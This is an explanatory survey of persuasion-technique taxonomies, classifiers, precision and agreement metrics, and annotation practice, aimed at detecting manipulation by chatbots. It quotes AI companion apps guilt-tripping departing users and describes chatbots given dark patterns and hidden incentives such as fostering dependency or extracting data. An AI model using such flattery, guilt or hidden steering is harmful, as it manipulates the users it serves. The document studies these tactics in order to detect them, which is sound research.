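# Classifying persuasion techniques in human and AI text, and using the classifiers to detect manipulation by AI systems

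## What is being detected, and how detection is scored

Persuasion-technique classification is the automatic labelling of text with the rhetorical techniques that appear in it. A persuasion technique is a named, recurring way of wording a message to make it more persuasive, such as an appeal to fear or a false claim of urgency. Researchers list the techniques, mark where they occur in a sample of text, and build software that assigns the same labels. They first did this for propaganda in news articles, and now also do it for chatbots, mainly to find out whether the chatbots manipulate their users. This assumes that a technique label is evidence of manipulation, which is only sometimes true.

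Several features of chatbots led researchers to extend this work beyond news. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, point out that a chatbot can adjust its approach after every answer the user gives, that a long conversation can influence the user in steps too small to notice, and that no human reviews most of what chatbots write. Conversation also seems to persuade better than a static message. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, describes a British study in which more than 42,000 people discussed political issues with language models. The conversations were 41% to 52% more effective at changing attitudes than single static messages, depending on the model.

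### Four questions about one reply

When a user says goodbye, a companion app (a chatbot sold as a friend or partner) may reply, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) recorded this reply in an audit of six commercial apps. The researchers sent each app 200 goodbyes and sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics. The paper labels this reply "emotional neglect", its term for suggesting that leaving would hurt the chatbot. In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used at least one of the tactics. The sixth, a wellness app, used none of them.

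Such a reply raises four separate questions: whether an AI wrote it, whether it is an attempt to persuade, which technique it uses, and whether it is manipulation. The first three are easy to answer for the companion's plea. An AI wrote it, it is an attempt to make the user stay, and it appeals to guilt. Most people would probably also call it manipulation, though some definitions would exclude it.

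Some texts are AI-written but not persuasive, such as the neutral reply De Freitas and his co-authors also tested, which wished the user a calm and peaceful day. People also write persuasive text. For *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) collected persuasive passages by human authors from news articles, diplomats' social media posts and Reddit arguments, had four language models rewrite them, and tested persuasion detectors on both the originals and the rewrites. A program that could only recognise AI writing would not detect the persuasion in the originals.

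A text can also use a technique without manipulating anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised March 2026) gives the example of graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body, which work by fear but are not obviously manipulative. Manipulation without such a technique is harder for a classifier to detect. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) instructed a chatbot to describe one Paris hotel warmly in two or three sentences and its rival in a single plain one, although the favoured hotel had lower ratings and a higher price. Such a reply need not contain a threat, a guilt trip or a falsehood, and a labeller who did not know the ratings and prices might see only an enthusiastic recommendation.

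### Persuasion, manipulation and their neighbours

El-Sayed and colleagues treat influence as the broadest category. Persuasion is influence over a belief or action that the person can, at least in theory, resist. Coercion, by contrast, works through "irresistible incentives", such as an imminent threat of bodily harm. Rational persuasion is persuasion that supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Simon describes this as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, but uses the word "persuasion" only for this kind, as some philosophers do. The wider usage suits classification better, because annotators have to label a technique before anyone has settled whether its use was fair.

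Manipulation is also persuasion on this scheme, and El-Sayed and colleagues define a manipulative output by three conditions:

- it is likely to convince users to shape, reinforce or change their behaviours, beliefs or preferences;
- it does so by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics (mental shortcuts), or by misrepresenting information;
- it does so in ways likely to subvert or degrade the person's autonomy in thinking, or the quality or integrity of their decision-making.

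Their definition of rational persuasion begins with the same condition about convincing users, so the two definitions differ only in the exploitation of biases and the damage to decision-making. A classifier can look for signs of exploitation in the text, but the text gives only indirect evidence of damage to decision-making, which happens in the reader's mind.

Deception is manipulation that instils a false belief, but a guilt trip can manipulate without one. The companion's plea is arguably both a guilt trip and deception, since El-Sayed and colleagues hold that AI systems have no emotions or bonds, and that any system projecting them always risks deceiving its users.

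Nudging is the deliberate use of subtle, non-coercive influences to get people to make better choices. A cafeteria manager might put healthier food at eye level, or a surgeon might describe an operation by its 90% survival rate instead of its 10% fatality rate. Philosophers disagree about which nudges are manipulative. Defenders of nudging say that some framing is unavoidable, because the surgeon has to give one figure first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with an analogy: passengers on a packed subway train inevitably bump into each other, but that does not entitle a job candidate to bump a rival out of the door just before it closes. Similarly, a chatbot must put some option first in any list of recommendations, but that does not justify every choice of which option to put first.

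### Must manipulation be hidden, intended or harmful?

The main disagreement about manipulation concerns these three conditions. An influential account by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defines manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition fits misdirection and gaslighting well, but it fits guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure poorly, because these are hard to miss and people ordinarily call them manipulation. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the influence nor the intention behind it, which counts against the possible defense that manipulators hide their intention instead of their influence.

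Two other accounts of manipulation don't require secrecy. One treats it as trickery that gives someone a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or unwarranted guilt. The other treats it as pressure, where the manipulator makes refusing worse for the person, though less so than coercion would. The companion's plea conceals very little, so it may not count as hidden influence. It does count as pressure, and also as trickery if guilt towards software is unwarranted. Each account excludes cases that another includes, and philosophers such as Shlomo Cohen have concluded that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions defines manipulation, and that cases only resemble clear examples to a greater or lesser degree. If Cohen is right, a classifier that answers yes or no imposes a sharp boundary that the concept doesn't have.

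Intent is a more awkward problem for software than for people. A program might test many versions of an app's notifications and keep whichever ones hold users longest. It could end up with messages that everyone would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. One response is to drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional, and another is to deny that the program manipulates. Intermediate positions are that the program manipulates in a looser sense, or that the manipulation lies in a lack of care, by the system or its designers, about how the influence works.

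El-Sayed and colleagues' definition for AI outputs leaves out intent and depends only on what a message is likely to do. Poonsiriwong and colleagues similarly allow that a dark pattern, a design or conversational behaviour that steers users against their own interests, can emerge from training without any explicit design goal. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) keeps the word "deliberately" in its definition. But one of its two main measures is how often a model's replies contain manipulative cues, which cannot by itself show that anything was deliberate. In practice, anyone who works from transcripts alone has to use a definition without intent or guess at the intent.

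Manipulation sometimes leaves its target better off. The encyclopedia entry gives the example of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to return, and a friend who manipulates her into staying away. The friend may have acted rightly on balance, but an honest way of helping her would still have been better. Few philosophers hold that manipulation is wrong only when it harms the target, although European law ties its prohibition to significant harm.

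### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish between process harm and outcome harm. Process harm comes from the way the influence works, when it bypasses or overrides a person's reasoning. Outcome harm is what happens to people as a result. On their account, rational persuasion causes no process harm, but it can cause outcome harm. For example, a chatbot might argue soundly for a healthier diet, and the user might then develop an eating disorder. Manipulation always involves process harm. Akbulut and colleagues explain that whether it also causes outcome harm depends on whether the attempt succeeds and whether the resulting change goes against the person's interests.

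The companion's plea shows that a message can use a manipulative technique without necessarily harming the user. De Freitas and colleagues randomly assigned 1,161 people to receive either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative ones at the end of a 15-minute chat. People who received the "I need you" message stayed for 42 seconds on average, compared with 16 seconds after the neutral farewell. The message kept people in the chat longer, but the extra 26 seconds probably harmed nobody. In a sample of the conversations that continued after this message, the researchers found pushback against the chatbot in about a fifth. Someone who objects to the plea because it appeals to guilt can object just as much when the user ignores it and leaves.

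Technique labels describe the process of persuasion. El-Sayed and colleagues focused on process partly because outcomes vary so much from person to person, while the wording is there in the transcript. For example, the same encouragement to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. They also hoped that reducing process harm would prevent many bad outcomes, but this has to be tested separately, and the evidence so far is mixed. In experiments with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict how far people changed their beliefs or behaviour.

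The process of persuasion is rarely purely rational or purely manipulative. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that their distinction between the two is hard to sustain in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites good medical evidence for exercise while shaming the client's body. A single chatbot message can also mix the two, so it matters how much text each label covers.

### How a text classifier works

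A text classifier is a program that takes a piece of text and returns a label. Developers can train one on examples that people have already labelled, or they can prompt a large language model with written definitions and no labelled examples (zero-shot classification). The text might be a paragraph, a turn (one party's message in a conversation) or a span (the exact stretch of words in which a technique occurs). The classifier might return yes or no, one label from a list, or any number of labels. The last option, multi-label classification, suits persuasion well because techniques overlap. The shares that De Freitas and colleagues report for their six tactics add up to 107%, so some of the replies must have contained more than one tactic.

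AI Watchdog, built by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, is a zero-shot classifier. After each exchange, it gives a language model the user's message, the chatbot's reply, and short definitions of five dark patterns. Sycophancy, for instance, is defined as "hollow flattery about the user". If the model returns one of the five categories, the tool can warn the user.

To choose a model, the researchers compared nine on 90 turns from six scripted conversations. The script called for a dark pattern at five points in each conversation, or 30 turns in all. The best model produced these counts:

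| | Script called for a dark pattern | Script called for a neutral turn |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 28 (true positives, TP) | 5 (false positives, FP) |
| No alert | 2 (false negatives, FN) | 55 (true negatives, TN) |

Three scores follow from the table. Precision is the share of alerts that were correct, and recall is the share of dark patterns that triggered an alert. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

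- Precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 28 / 33 = 85%
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 28 / 30 = 93%
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 89%

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a classifier can't score well by flagging nearly every turn or almost none. The worst of the nine models raised an alert on 84 of the 90 turns. It caught every dark pattern, for a recall of 100%, but its precision was 36%. The ordinary average of the two is 68%, while the model's F1 was 53%. Accuracy, the share of all turns classified correctly, can be high even when a classifier raises too few alerts. A program that never raised an alert would be right on 60 of these 90 turns but would catch no dark patterns.

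Precision also depends on the base rate, which is how common the target is in the text being examined. A third of these test turns were supposed to contain a dark pattern. If only one turn in a hundred did, and the best model kept the same error rates, then in 1,000 turns it would catch about 9 of the 10 dark patterns and raise about 83 false alarms. Roughly nine alerts in ten would be wrong.

All of these scores measure agreement with a set of reference labels, and the reference can be wrong too. Here it was a script, which the chatbot did not always carry out. Two of the researchers therefore read 150 turns from the later experiment without seeing the script, and each judged for themselves whether a dark pattern was present. They agreed on 90.7% of the turns. Some of that agreement would have arisen by luck, since most turns were harmless and both readers usually answered no. Cohen's kappa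 corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement to expect by chance. Each reader found a dark pattern in 47 of the 150 turns, or 31%. Two people answering at random at that rate would both say yes about 10% of the time and both say no about 47% of the time, which makes pₑ about 0.57. Kappa is then (0.907 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57), or 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. That is a respectable figure. But both readers had studied the same codebook, so it tells us that they applied its definitions in much the same way, and leaves open whether those definitions pick out manipulation.

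## Choosing the list of techniques

Researchers have to decide which techniques to look for and how to define them before they can label a text, and no standard list exists. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues, 2019) compared three earlier lists of propaganda techniques, which had 7, at least 24 and 69 entries. Much of the difference arose because one author's broad technique could cover several of another's narrow ones.

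A classifier detects only the techniques on its list, so the choice of list partly determines how manipulative a chatbot appears. Most lists come from research on news, memes, online arguments or film dialogue, and they fit those texts better than they fit a chatbot's advice.

### Propaganda in the news

Earlier researchers usually gave every article the label of the outlet that published it. Da San Martino and colleagues objected that propagandistic outlets also publish objective articles, which make them look credible, and that respected outlets occasionally publish propaganda. They had professional annotators mark the exact words in which a technique occurred. This also meant they did not have to prove intent, which *Findings of the NLP4IF-2019 Shared Task on Fine-Grained Propaganda Detection* (2019), the report on a competition that used the same data, describes as difficult.

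The list had 18 techniques, which fall roughly into three kinds:

- **Emotive or emphatic wording:** loaded language, name calling, exaggeration or minimisation, appeal to fear or prejudice, flag-waving (playing on pride in a nation or group), slogans, and repetition.
- **Bad arguments:** causal oversimplification, appeal to authority, the black-and-white fallacy, bandwagon ("everyone is doing it"), reductio ad Hitlerum (rejecting an idea because a hated group likes it), straw man, red herring, and whataboutism (answering criticism with a charge of hypocrisy).
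- **Ways to unsettle or end a discussion:** doubt, deliberate vagueness, and the thought-terminating cliché, a stock phrase such as "it is what it is".

The researchers included a technique only if it occurred in journalism and an annotator could recognise it without looking anything up. The second condition ruled out card stacking, the selective presentation of facts that favour one side, because the annotator would have to know which facts were missing. The propaganda list therefore has no label for the main fault of the biased hotel recommendation in the AI Watchdog experiment, which was close to card stacking. The researchers did not apply the second condition strictly, though. They included causal oversimplification (naming one cause where there are several), which an annotator can't recognise without knowing something about the causes.

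The annotators found 7,485 instances in 451 articles. Loaded language and name calling made up just over half of them. The least common were bandwagon and vagueness, with 17 instances each, and straw man, with 15.

### From 18 labels to 25

Classifiers are hard to train on rare labels because there are too few examples to learn from. Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues (2020) therefore cut the list to 14 techniques for *SemEval-2020 Task 11*, part of a yearly series of competitions in which teams test language software on shared data. They merged straw man and red herring into whataboutism, since all three divert attention from the argument. They also merged bandwagon with reductio ad Hitlerum, since both judge an idea by who supports it, and dropped vagueness because it did not fit with any other technique.

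The first merger produced a label that is still meaningful. The second combined appeals like "everyone is doing it" with attacks like "only communists think that", so a reader cannot tell from the label whether the text recommended an idea or condemned it.

Dimitrov, Bin Ali and colleagues (2021) studied persuasion techniques in memes in *SemEval-2021 Task 6*. They separated the merged labels again, restored vagueness and added four techniques, for a total of 22. Two of the new techniques, smears and glittering generalities (appealing words such as "freedom" attached to a person or cause), apply to both text and images. The other two, transfer (projecting the good or bad qualities of one thing onto another) and appeal to strong emotions, apply only to images. Smears were the most common technique, with 602 instances in 950 memes when annotators considered text and image together. The 2019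 list had no label for smears, so an annotator using it would have had to label them as doubt or name calling, or leave them out.

The 2024 competition, also on memes, again had 22 techniques, now arranged in a hierarchy, according to *BCAmirs at SemEval-2024 Task 4* (2024), a paper by one of the competing teams. Between the two, the 2023 organisers had returned to news, this time in nine languages, with 23 techniques in six groups. They renamed several of the original 18 and had five more:

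- questioning the reputation, which is largely the "smears" of 2021;
- appeal to values, which is close to glittering generalities;
- appeal to hypocrisy;
- consequential oversimplification, better known as the slippery slope;
- appeal to time, the claim that the moment for action has come.

Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues (2025), in *SlavicNLP 2025 Shared Task*, took over the 2023 list and added false equivalence and appeal to pity. They used it on parliamentary debates and social media in five Slavic languages. The result is the longest list in this line, with 25 techniques:

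| Group | Techniques |
|---|---|
| Attack on reputation | Casting doubt; questioning the reputation; name calling; appeal to hypocrisy; guilt by association (formerly reductio ad Hitlerum) |
| Justification | Appeals to authority, to values, to popularity (formerly bandwagon), and to fear or prejudice; flag-waving |
| Distraction | Appeal to pity; red herring; straw man; whataboutism |
| Simplification | False equivalence; false dilemma (formerly the black-and-white fallacy); causal and consequential oversimplification |
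| Call | Appeal to time; slogans; conversation killer (formerly the thought-terminating cliché) |
| Manipulative wording | Loaded language; vagueness or confusion; exaggeration or minimisation; repetition |

Appeal to pity matters for chatbots because its definition also covers guilt. None of the 18 techniques in the 2019 list was about guilt, but the companion app's message "Please don't leave, I need you!" now counts as an appeal to pity.

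With 25 labels, some distinctions are very fine. Casting doubt targets a person's competence or credibility, while questioning the reputation targets their moral character. An appeal to hypocrisy stays on the topic under discussion, while whataboutism changes it. Definitions can also be hard to apply when the technique sounds simple. In *Multilabel Classification of Persuasion Techniques with self-improving LLM agent*, Sawiński, Węcel and Księżniak (2025) had a language model apply the 25 definitions. Where its answer differed from the human label, they prompted it to suggest a better definition. Half of the 1,038 suggestions concerned just three labels: repetition, slogans and name calling. The revised definitions were about three times as long as the originals, and the added text mostly made them broader. Some of the disagreements may come from mistakes by the model or in the human labels,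 but "repetition" could also be hard to apply because people repeat words for many reasons, and a definition has to separate the persuasive ones from the rest.

All of these lists describe a speaker talking to an audience about somebody else, such as a rival politician, a foreign country or a minority group. A chatbot usually talks to one person about that person's own life. It can praise the user, claim to be fond of them, or suggest that they have misremembered something, and even the list of 25 has no label for any of these.

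### Lists from psychology and from conversations

The best-known list in psychology comes from Robert Cialdini, who studied experiments on compliance and the methods of salespeople and fundraisers. His 1984 book *Influence* has six principles: reciprocity, commitment and consistency, social proof, authority, liking, and scarcity. Flattery belongs under liking, since people tend to agree with those who praise them. The principles cover both honest and deceptive persuasion, so a doctor citing a good trial and an actor in a white coat both rely on authority. They are awkward as labels for text because they explain why people comply, and the reason may not appear in the passage being labelled. For example, a favour that creates a sense of obligation may have happened many turns before the request, or outside the conversation.

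*Persuasion for Good* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2019) is a collection of conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to give money to charity. Its ten strategies are closer to what a chatbot might do. They include emotional appeals, personal stories, questions to the other person, and the foot-in-the-door technique, which starts with a small request so that a larger one is easier to accept. The labels do not indicate whether a strategy was fair, a question that may have seemed less pressing for charity fundraising.

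*MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) looks at abuse between individuals. It defines mental manipulation as using language to influence, alter or control someone's psychological state or perception for the manipulator's benefit. Its 4,000 dialogues come from film scripts, and its labels draw on the psychologist George Simon's work on manipulative people. Annotators first decided whether a dialogue contained manipulation. If it did, they could choose up to three of 11 techniques, such as accusation and shaming. They could also choose up to two vulnerabilities, from a list of five, that the manipulator exploited in the victim.

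Judging whether a dialogue is manipulative before labelling its techniques has an advantage, because a fair accusation can then go unlabelled. But the first judgement relies on the annotator's general sense of what manipulation is, and the list has no names for acceptable persuasion. The definition also excludes manipulating someone for their own good, as the friend does in the encyclopedia's example of the abusive partner.

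Kong, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *SafePersuasion*, tried to name both sides. Their scheme has two levels. An annotator decides whether a comment is rational persuasion or manipulation, and then which technique it uses:

| Type | Technique | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Empirical evidence | Supports a claim with data, statistics and facts |
| | Logical appeal | Supports an argument with reasoning and evidence |
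| | Personal disclosure | Shares personal stories, experiences or opinions |
| | Persuasive inquiry | Asks questions that help the other person reflect, confirm the argument or encourage reasoning |
| Manipulation | Authority appeal | Justifies a claim by the name or opinion of an authority |
| | Negative emotional appeal | Stimulates guilt, fear, regret, shame or similar emotions |
| | Othering | Sets a good "us" against a bad "them" |
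| | Scarcity | Creates a sense of shortage or urgency |
| | Social conformity | Uses the tendency to follow the norms of one's group |
| | Status quo bias | Uses the tendency to prefer things as they are |

Kong and colleagues collected techniques from earlier studies, removed near-duplicates, and sorted the rest based on previous research and the techniques' definitions. They put authority, scarcity and status quo bias under manipulation because earlier researchers had linked them to mental shortcuts. As a result, every appeal to authority counts as manipulation, even when the authority is right. They also left out misinformation as beyond the scope of the study, so the list has no label for invented statistics. An annotator might well label one "empirical evidence", which counts as rational.

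The researchers applied the scheme to 1,887 short comments from a Reddit forum where people try to change each other's minds. Of the 722 manipulative comments, 418 were negative emotional appeals, 163 were othering, seven were appeals to authority and three used status quo bias. These numbers don't measure how common the techniques are on Reddit, because the researchers had used language models to select comments that looked persuasive. The list doesn't include flattery, and 80 of the manipulative comments, about one in nine, went under "others" because no technique fitted.

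### Lists made for AI systems

El-Sayed and colleagues classify AI persuasion by six mechanisms: trust and rapport, anthropomorphism, personalisation, deception and lack of transparency, manipulative strategies, and alteration of the choice environment. This list suits designers, who can change how much a system personalises its answers or how human it sounds. It suits annotators less well, because they can't tell from a single reply whether the system adapted it to the user. Kong and colleagues borrowed several techniques from the list, but found some definitions abstract (gaslighting, for example) and others overlapping (threats and negative emotions). They also point out that the list breaks down manipulation in detail but not rational persuasion.

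DarkBench (Kran and colleagues, 2025) is a set of test prompts for chatbots, which Akbulut and colleagues describe as covering manipulative design patterns. It has six categories:

- brand bias, or favouring the developer's own products;
- user retention, or encouraging the user to become attached to the chatbot;
- sycophancy;
- anthropomorphism;
- harmful generation;
- sneaking, or changing the meaning of a user's text while appearing only to edit it.

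None of the propaganda lists covers brand bias or sneaking, which make sense only for software that a company has built to serve a user. Harmful generation is not a persuasion technique. Each category describes a way a chatbot can fail its user, so there are no labels for acceptable persuasion.

The longest list of tactics for chatbots comes from Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*. They call their taxonomy PUPPET. It has 17 tactics, each with a definition and an example sentence:

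- **Emotion:** fear or threat, guilt, shame spirals (turning a small fault into a general inadequacy), flattery, anger, hope, and pity.
- **Attention and effort:** defaults, framing as a gain or a loss, scarcity, and foot-in-the-door.
- **Social norms:** threats to the user's standing among peers, authority, bandwagon, group loyalty, and prestige transfer (associating an option with admired people).
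- **Self-doubt:** gaslighting.

This list finally gives flattery its own label, defined as praise or validation that increases liking and lowers resistance to persuasion. But a sentence's wording may reveal little about whether it uses a given technique. The example for gaslighting is "Are you sure that's really what you want?", which a careful financial adviser might also ask a client.

PUPPET deals with this by adding information that is not in the text. Shen and colleagues ask first whether the influence is manipulation, considering how hidden it is, whether it exploits a vulnerability and how closely it targets the individual. They then ask separately whether it is wrong, which depends on whose interests it serves, how vulnerable the user is, and whether the user can reverse the decision. For their experiment they wrote five hidden incentives for a chatbot, and each has a harmful and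 a prosocial version:

1. dependency and engagement;
2. productivity over well-being;
3. data extraction and erosion of privacy;
4. commercial influence;
5. informational influence.

Chatbots with a prosocial incentive used the same tactics as those with a harmful one. An annotator therefore cannot tell from a label such as "guilt" which kind of incentive the chatbot had. Researchers who assign the incentives know which one each chatbot had, but someone auditing a commercial chatbot usually has only the conversation.

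### Scores instead of labels

Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion Index*, avoid the yes-or-no question by scoring a text on 15 dimensions. They arrange these under Aristotle's three kinds of appeal:

- **Logos (reason):** evidence, specificity, logic and cohesion, argumentation, and acknowledgement of the opponent's view.
- **Ethos (character):** authority and credibility, politeness, commitment, and style.
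- **Pathos (emotion):** sentiment, impact, engagement, reciprocity, scarcity and urgency, and propaganda.

Each dimension is the average of several smaller features, 55 in all. For most features, the software counts matches with a word list or a pattern and converts the count into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 − e^(−0.5r)

where r is the number of matches per 100 tokens (roughly, words). Two matches per 100 tokens give a score of 0.63, and eight or more give nearly 1. Anyone can trace a score back to the words that produced it, which is harder with a large neural network.

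The score measures density, so a matching phrase counts for less in a longer chatbot reply. A single match gives r = 2 and a score of 0.63 in a 50-token reply, but r = 0.2 and a score of about 0.10 in a 500-token reply. This seems right for a word that contributes to the general tone, but not for a threat, since one threat in a long and otherwise pleasant answer may be the only part the user remembers. Gong and colleagues record some rare signals as yes or no, which avoids the problem for those signals.

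Gong and colleagues state that their scores are neutral by design and do not show whether a claim is true or an argument is valid. An invented statistic can therefore raise the evidence score as much as a real one. They also designed the index so that other researchers can replace a word list with a better detector without changing the 15 dimensions.

The table below compares the lists. A "no" in the last column means that a label alone does not distinguish manipulation from acceptable persuasion.

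| List | Unit of text | Number of labels | Separates manipulation from acceptable persuasion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Da San Martino and colleagues, 2019 | Span in a news article | 18 | No |
| Da San Martino and colleagues, 2020 | Span in a news article | 14 | No |
| Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021 | Span in a meme's text, or whole meme | 22, of which 20 for text | No |
| SemEval 2023 | Span or paragraph in a news article | 23 in six groups | No |
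| SemEval 2024 | Meme | 22 in a hierarchy | No |
| Piskorski and colleagues, 2025 | Span, with tests on whole paragraphs | 25 in six groups | No |
| Cialdini | None fixed | 6 | No |
| *Persuasion for Good* | Part of a conversation | 10 | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Whole film dialogue | 11, plus 5 vulnerabilities | Yes, by a separate question asked first |
| Kong and colleagues | Reddit comment | 10 | Yes, 4 rational and 6 manipulative |
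| El-Sayed and colleagues | None fixed | 6 mechanisms | In its definitions, but with detailed techniques only for manipulation |
| DarkBench | Reply to one prompt | 6 | No labels for acceptable persuasion |
| Shen and colleagues | Turn for tactics, conversation for incentives | 17, plus 5 incentives | By a separate judgement, not by the tactic |
| Gong and colleagues | Any passage | 15 scores | No |

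### One reply under four lists

Suppose a user tells a health chatbot that they have had chest pain for an hour, it has spread to their left arm, and they plan to wait until morning. The chatbot replies: "You know your own body better than most people do. But chest pain that spreads to the arm can mean a heart attack, and waiting until morning could kill you. Cardiologists say to call an ambulance immediately. Please don't make me worry about you all night."

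This is how an annotator might label the four sentences:

| Sentence | Da San Martino and colleagues, 2019 | Piskorski and colleagues | Kong and colleagues | Shen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for the user | None | None | None | Flattery |
| Heart attack warning | Appeal to fear | Appeal to fear | Negative emotional appeal (manipulation) or empirical evidence (rational) | Fear or threat |
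| Cardiologists' advice | Appeal to authority, unless the warning counts as supporting evidence | Appeal to authority | Authority appeal (manipulation) | Authority |
| Plea not to cause worry | None | Appeal to pity | Negative emotional appeal (manipulation) | Guilt |

Depending on the list, two, three or four of the sentences contain a technique. Only PUPPET has a label for the praise. The propaganda lists define "loaded language" to include positive words, so an annotator might apply that label to a stronger compliment, but this one is too mild. Someone who audited a chatbot with either of those lists could report that it rarely used persuasion techniques even if it constantly flattered its users.

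The warning is the hardest sentence to label. It is frightening because the danger is real, and the user needs to know about it. Yet none of the four definitions of a fear appeal requires the annotator to check whether the danger is real. Shen and colleagues' definition comes closest because it refers to fear that "biases decisions", and an annotator could argue that a true warning improves this decision. In Kong and colleagues' scheme, the warning fits a definition under rational persuasion because it states a medical fact, and another under manipulation because it causes fear. Their published counts add up to exactly one technique per comment, so an annotator would have to choose between the two.

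The cardiologists' advice raises a similar difficulty. Piskorski and colleagues say that citing a valid authority is not a fallacy, but they give valid and invalid authorities the same label if the text uses the authority's weight to support its claim. The narrower 2019 definition applies only when the writer offers no other evidence. Kong and colleagues count the sentence as manipulation either way.

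The plea is the only sentence that seems clearly objectionable, because the chatbot falsely claims it will lie awake worrying, but the 2019 list has no label for it. A score that added up the labels would rate the plea no worse than the advice to call an ambulance. Under Kong and colleagues' scheme, an annotator who chose "negative emotional appeal" for the warning would count three sentences as manipulative, even though the reply might save the user's life.

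### Few labels or many, neutral or condemning

A longer list of techniques gives a more informative result. A developer who learns that a chatbot uses guilt can look for the cause more easily than one who learns only that it is "manipulative". But each additional label needs examples, and rare techniques may never have enough. Kong and colleagues found only three comments that used status quo bias, too few to train a classifier or test one properly. Annotators also need more time to learn a longer list. Da San Martino and colleagues decided against using untrained online workers partly because 18 techniques take so long to learn, and 25 would take longer.

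Groups offer a reasonable compromise. With the six groups of the 2025 list, researchers can record the specific technique but report results by group, such as "distraction" or "attack on reputation", when there are few examples of each technique. This works only if the techniques in a group have something in common that matters to the reader. The 2020 merger of whataboutism, straw man and red herring would meet this condition, but the merger of bandwagon with reductio ad Hitlerum would not. For chatbots, I expect a short list that includes flattery, guilt and false urgency to be more useful than a long one that separates whataboutism from appeals to hypocrisy.

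Choosing between neutral and condemning labels is harder, and propaganda researchers have never quite settled the question. The 2020 competition was called "Detection of Propaganda Techniques in News Articles", but a year later Dimitrov and colleagues called it "Detection of Persuasion Techniques in News Articles". Many of the definitions imply disapproval despite the neutral new name, and one of the six groups in the 2025 list is still called "manipulative wording". So someone who reads that a chatbot used five "persuasion techniques" cannot tell whether this is a criticism.

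Condemning labels make the result easy to interpret, since more of them is worse. But whoever wrote the list judged each technique without knowing the facts of any particular conversation, so the heart attack warning may be wrongly counted as manipulation, and an invented statistic as rational persuasion. Neutral labels avoid this problem but don't show whether a text is manipulative. Someone still has to decide whether the fear was warranted, the authority genuine or the praise sincere.

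For chatbots, asking the two questions separately seems better. An annotator would record that a reply appeals to fear, and then judge whether the danger is real and whether the reply describes it fairly. This takes longer, and the second judgement often requires medical, financial or other knowledge the annotator doesn't have. But the second judgement matters most in those fields, because a good adviser on health or money often has to tell people something frightening.

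## Labelling text and measuring agreement

Once researchers have a list of techniques, annotators use it to label real text. Researchers train and test classifiers on these labels, so labelling mistakes affect both training and testing. Researchers usually choose the unit of text, write guidelines, train annotators, have at least two of them label the same text independently, resolve disagreements, and report how much the annotators agreed. Even trained annotators tend to agree poorly on persuasion techniques until they have discussed their labels.

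### Choosing the unit

The smallest unit annotators label is the span. Spans vary greatly in length. In the 2019 news corpus of Da San Martino and colleagues, instances of loaded language averaged 24 characters and appeals to authority averaged 131, longer than the average sentence. Marking spans shows exactly which words the label applies to, but it also gives annotators more to disagree about, because they have to notice the passage, decide where it starts and stops, and name the technique.

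Labelling whole sentences removes the need to decide where a span begins and ends. Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026), in *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages*, had annotators mark spans in 222 Bulgarian, Polish and Russian documents and then converted the spans to sentence labels. The drawback of sentence labelling is that some techniques depend on earlier text. To recognise a straw man, for example, an annotator has to remember what the opponent originally argued.

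Larger units supply more context, but they are also more likely to contain a persuasion technique. In the Polish parliamentary debates of the 2026 corpus, 46% of sentences contained at least one. In the Polish test data for the 2025 competition, where Piskorski and colleagues used paragraphs as the unit, 63% of paragraphs did. A report that "63% of the text" uses persuasion techniques may therefore reflect the choice of unit as much as how the speakers argue.

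For chatbots, the obvious unit to label is the turn, since a developer can trace a fault to one reply and a tool can attach a warning to it. In the AI Watchdog study, Poonsiriwong and colleagues showed their two coders one reply at a time, with the user message before it. Both coders identified harmful advice in all 12 of the turns scripted to contain it. They did less well on "sneaking", defined there as introducing a topic the user never raised. Of the eight scripted cases, one coder identified five and the other seven. Eight turns are too few to prove much, but a coder who sees a single exchange can't know whether the user raised the topic earlier in the conversation.

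A label for the whole conversation can capture pressure that builds gradually. Wang and colleagues labelled whole conversations in MentalManip, whose film dialogues average 6.5 utterances. But two annotators can agree that a conversation is manipulative while thinking of different lines, and a developer can't tell from the label which reply to fix. For long chatbot conversations, it seems best to have annotators read the whole conversation but label each turn.

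### Guidelines, training and disputes

*Holistic Inter-Annotator Agreement and Corpus Coherence Estimation* (Stefanovitch and Piskorski, 2023) describes one of the largest efforts of this kind. About 40 annotators labelled some 1,600 news articles in six languages, using the 23 techniques in the 2023 list. They first read a 60-page guide, answered multiple-choice exercises and labelled practice documents. At least two people then labelled each article independently, and each pair received a weekly report of its conflicting labels.

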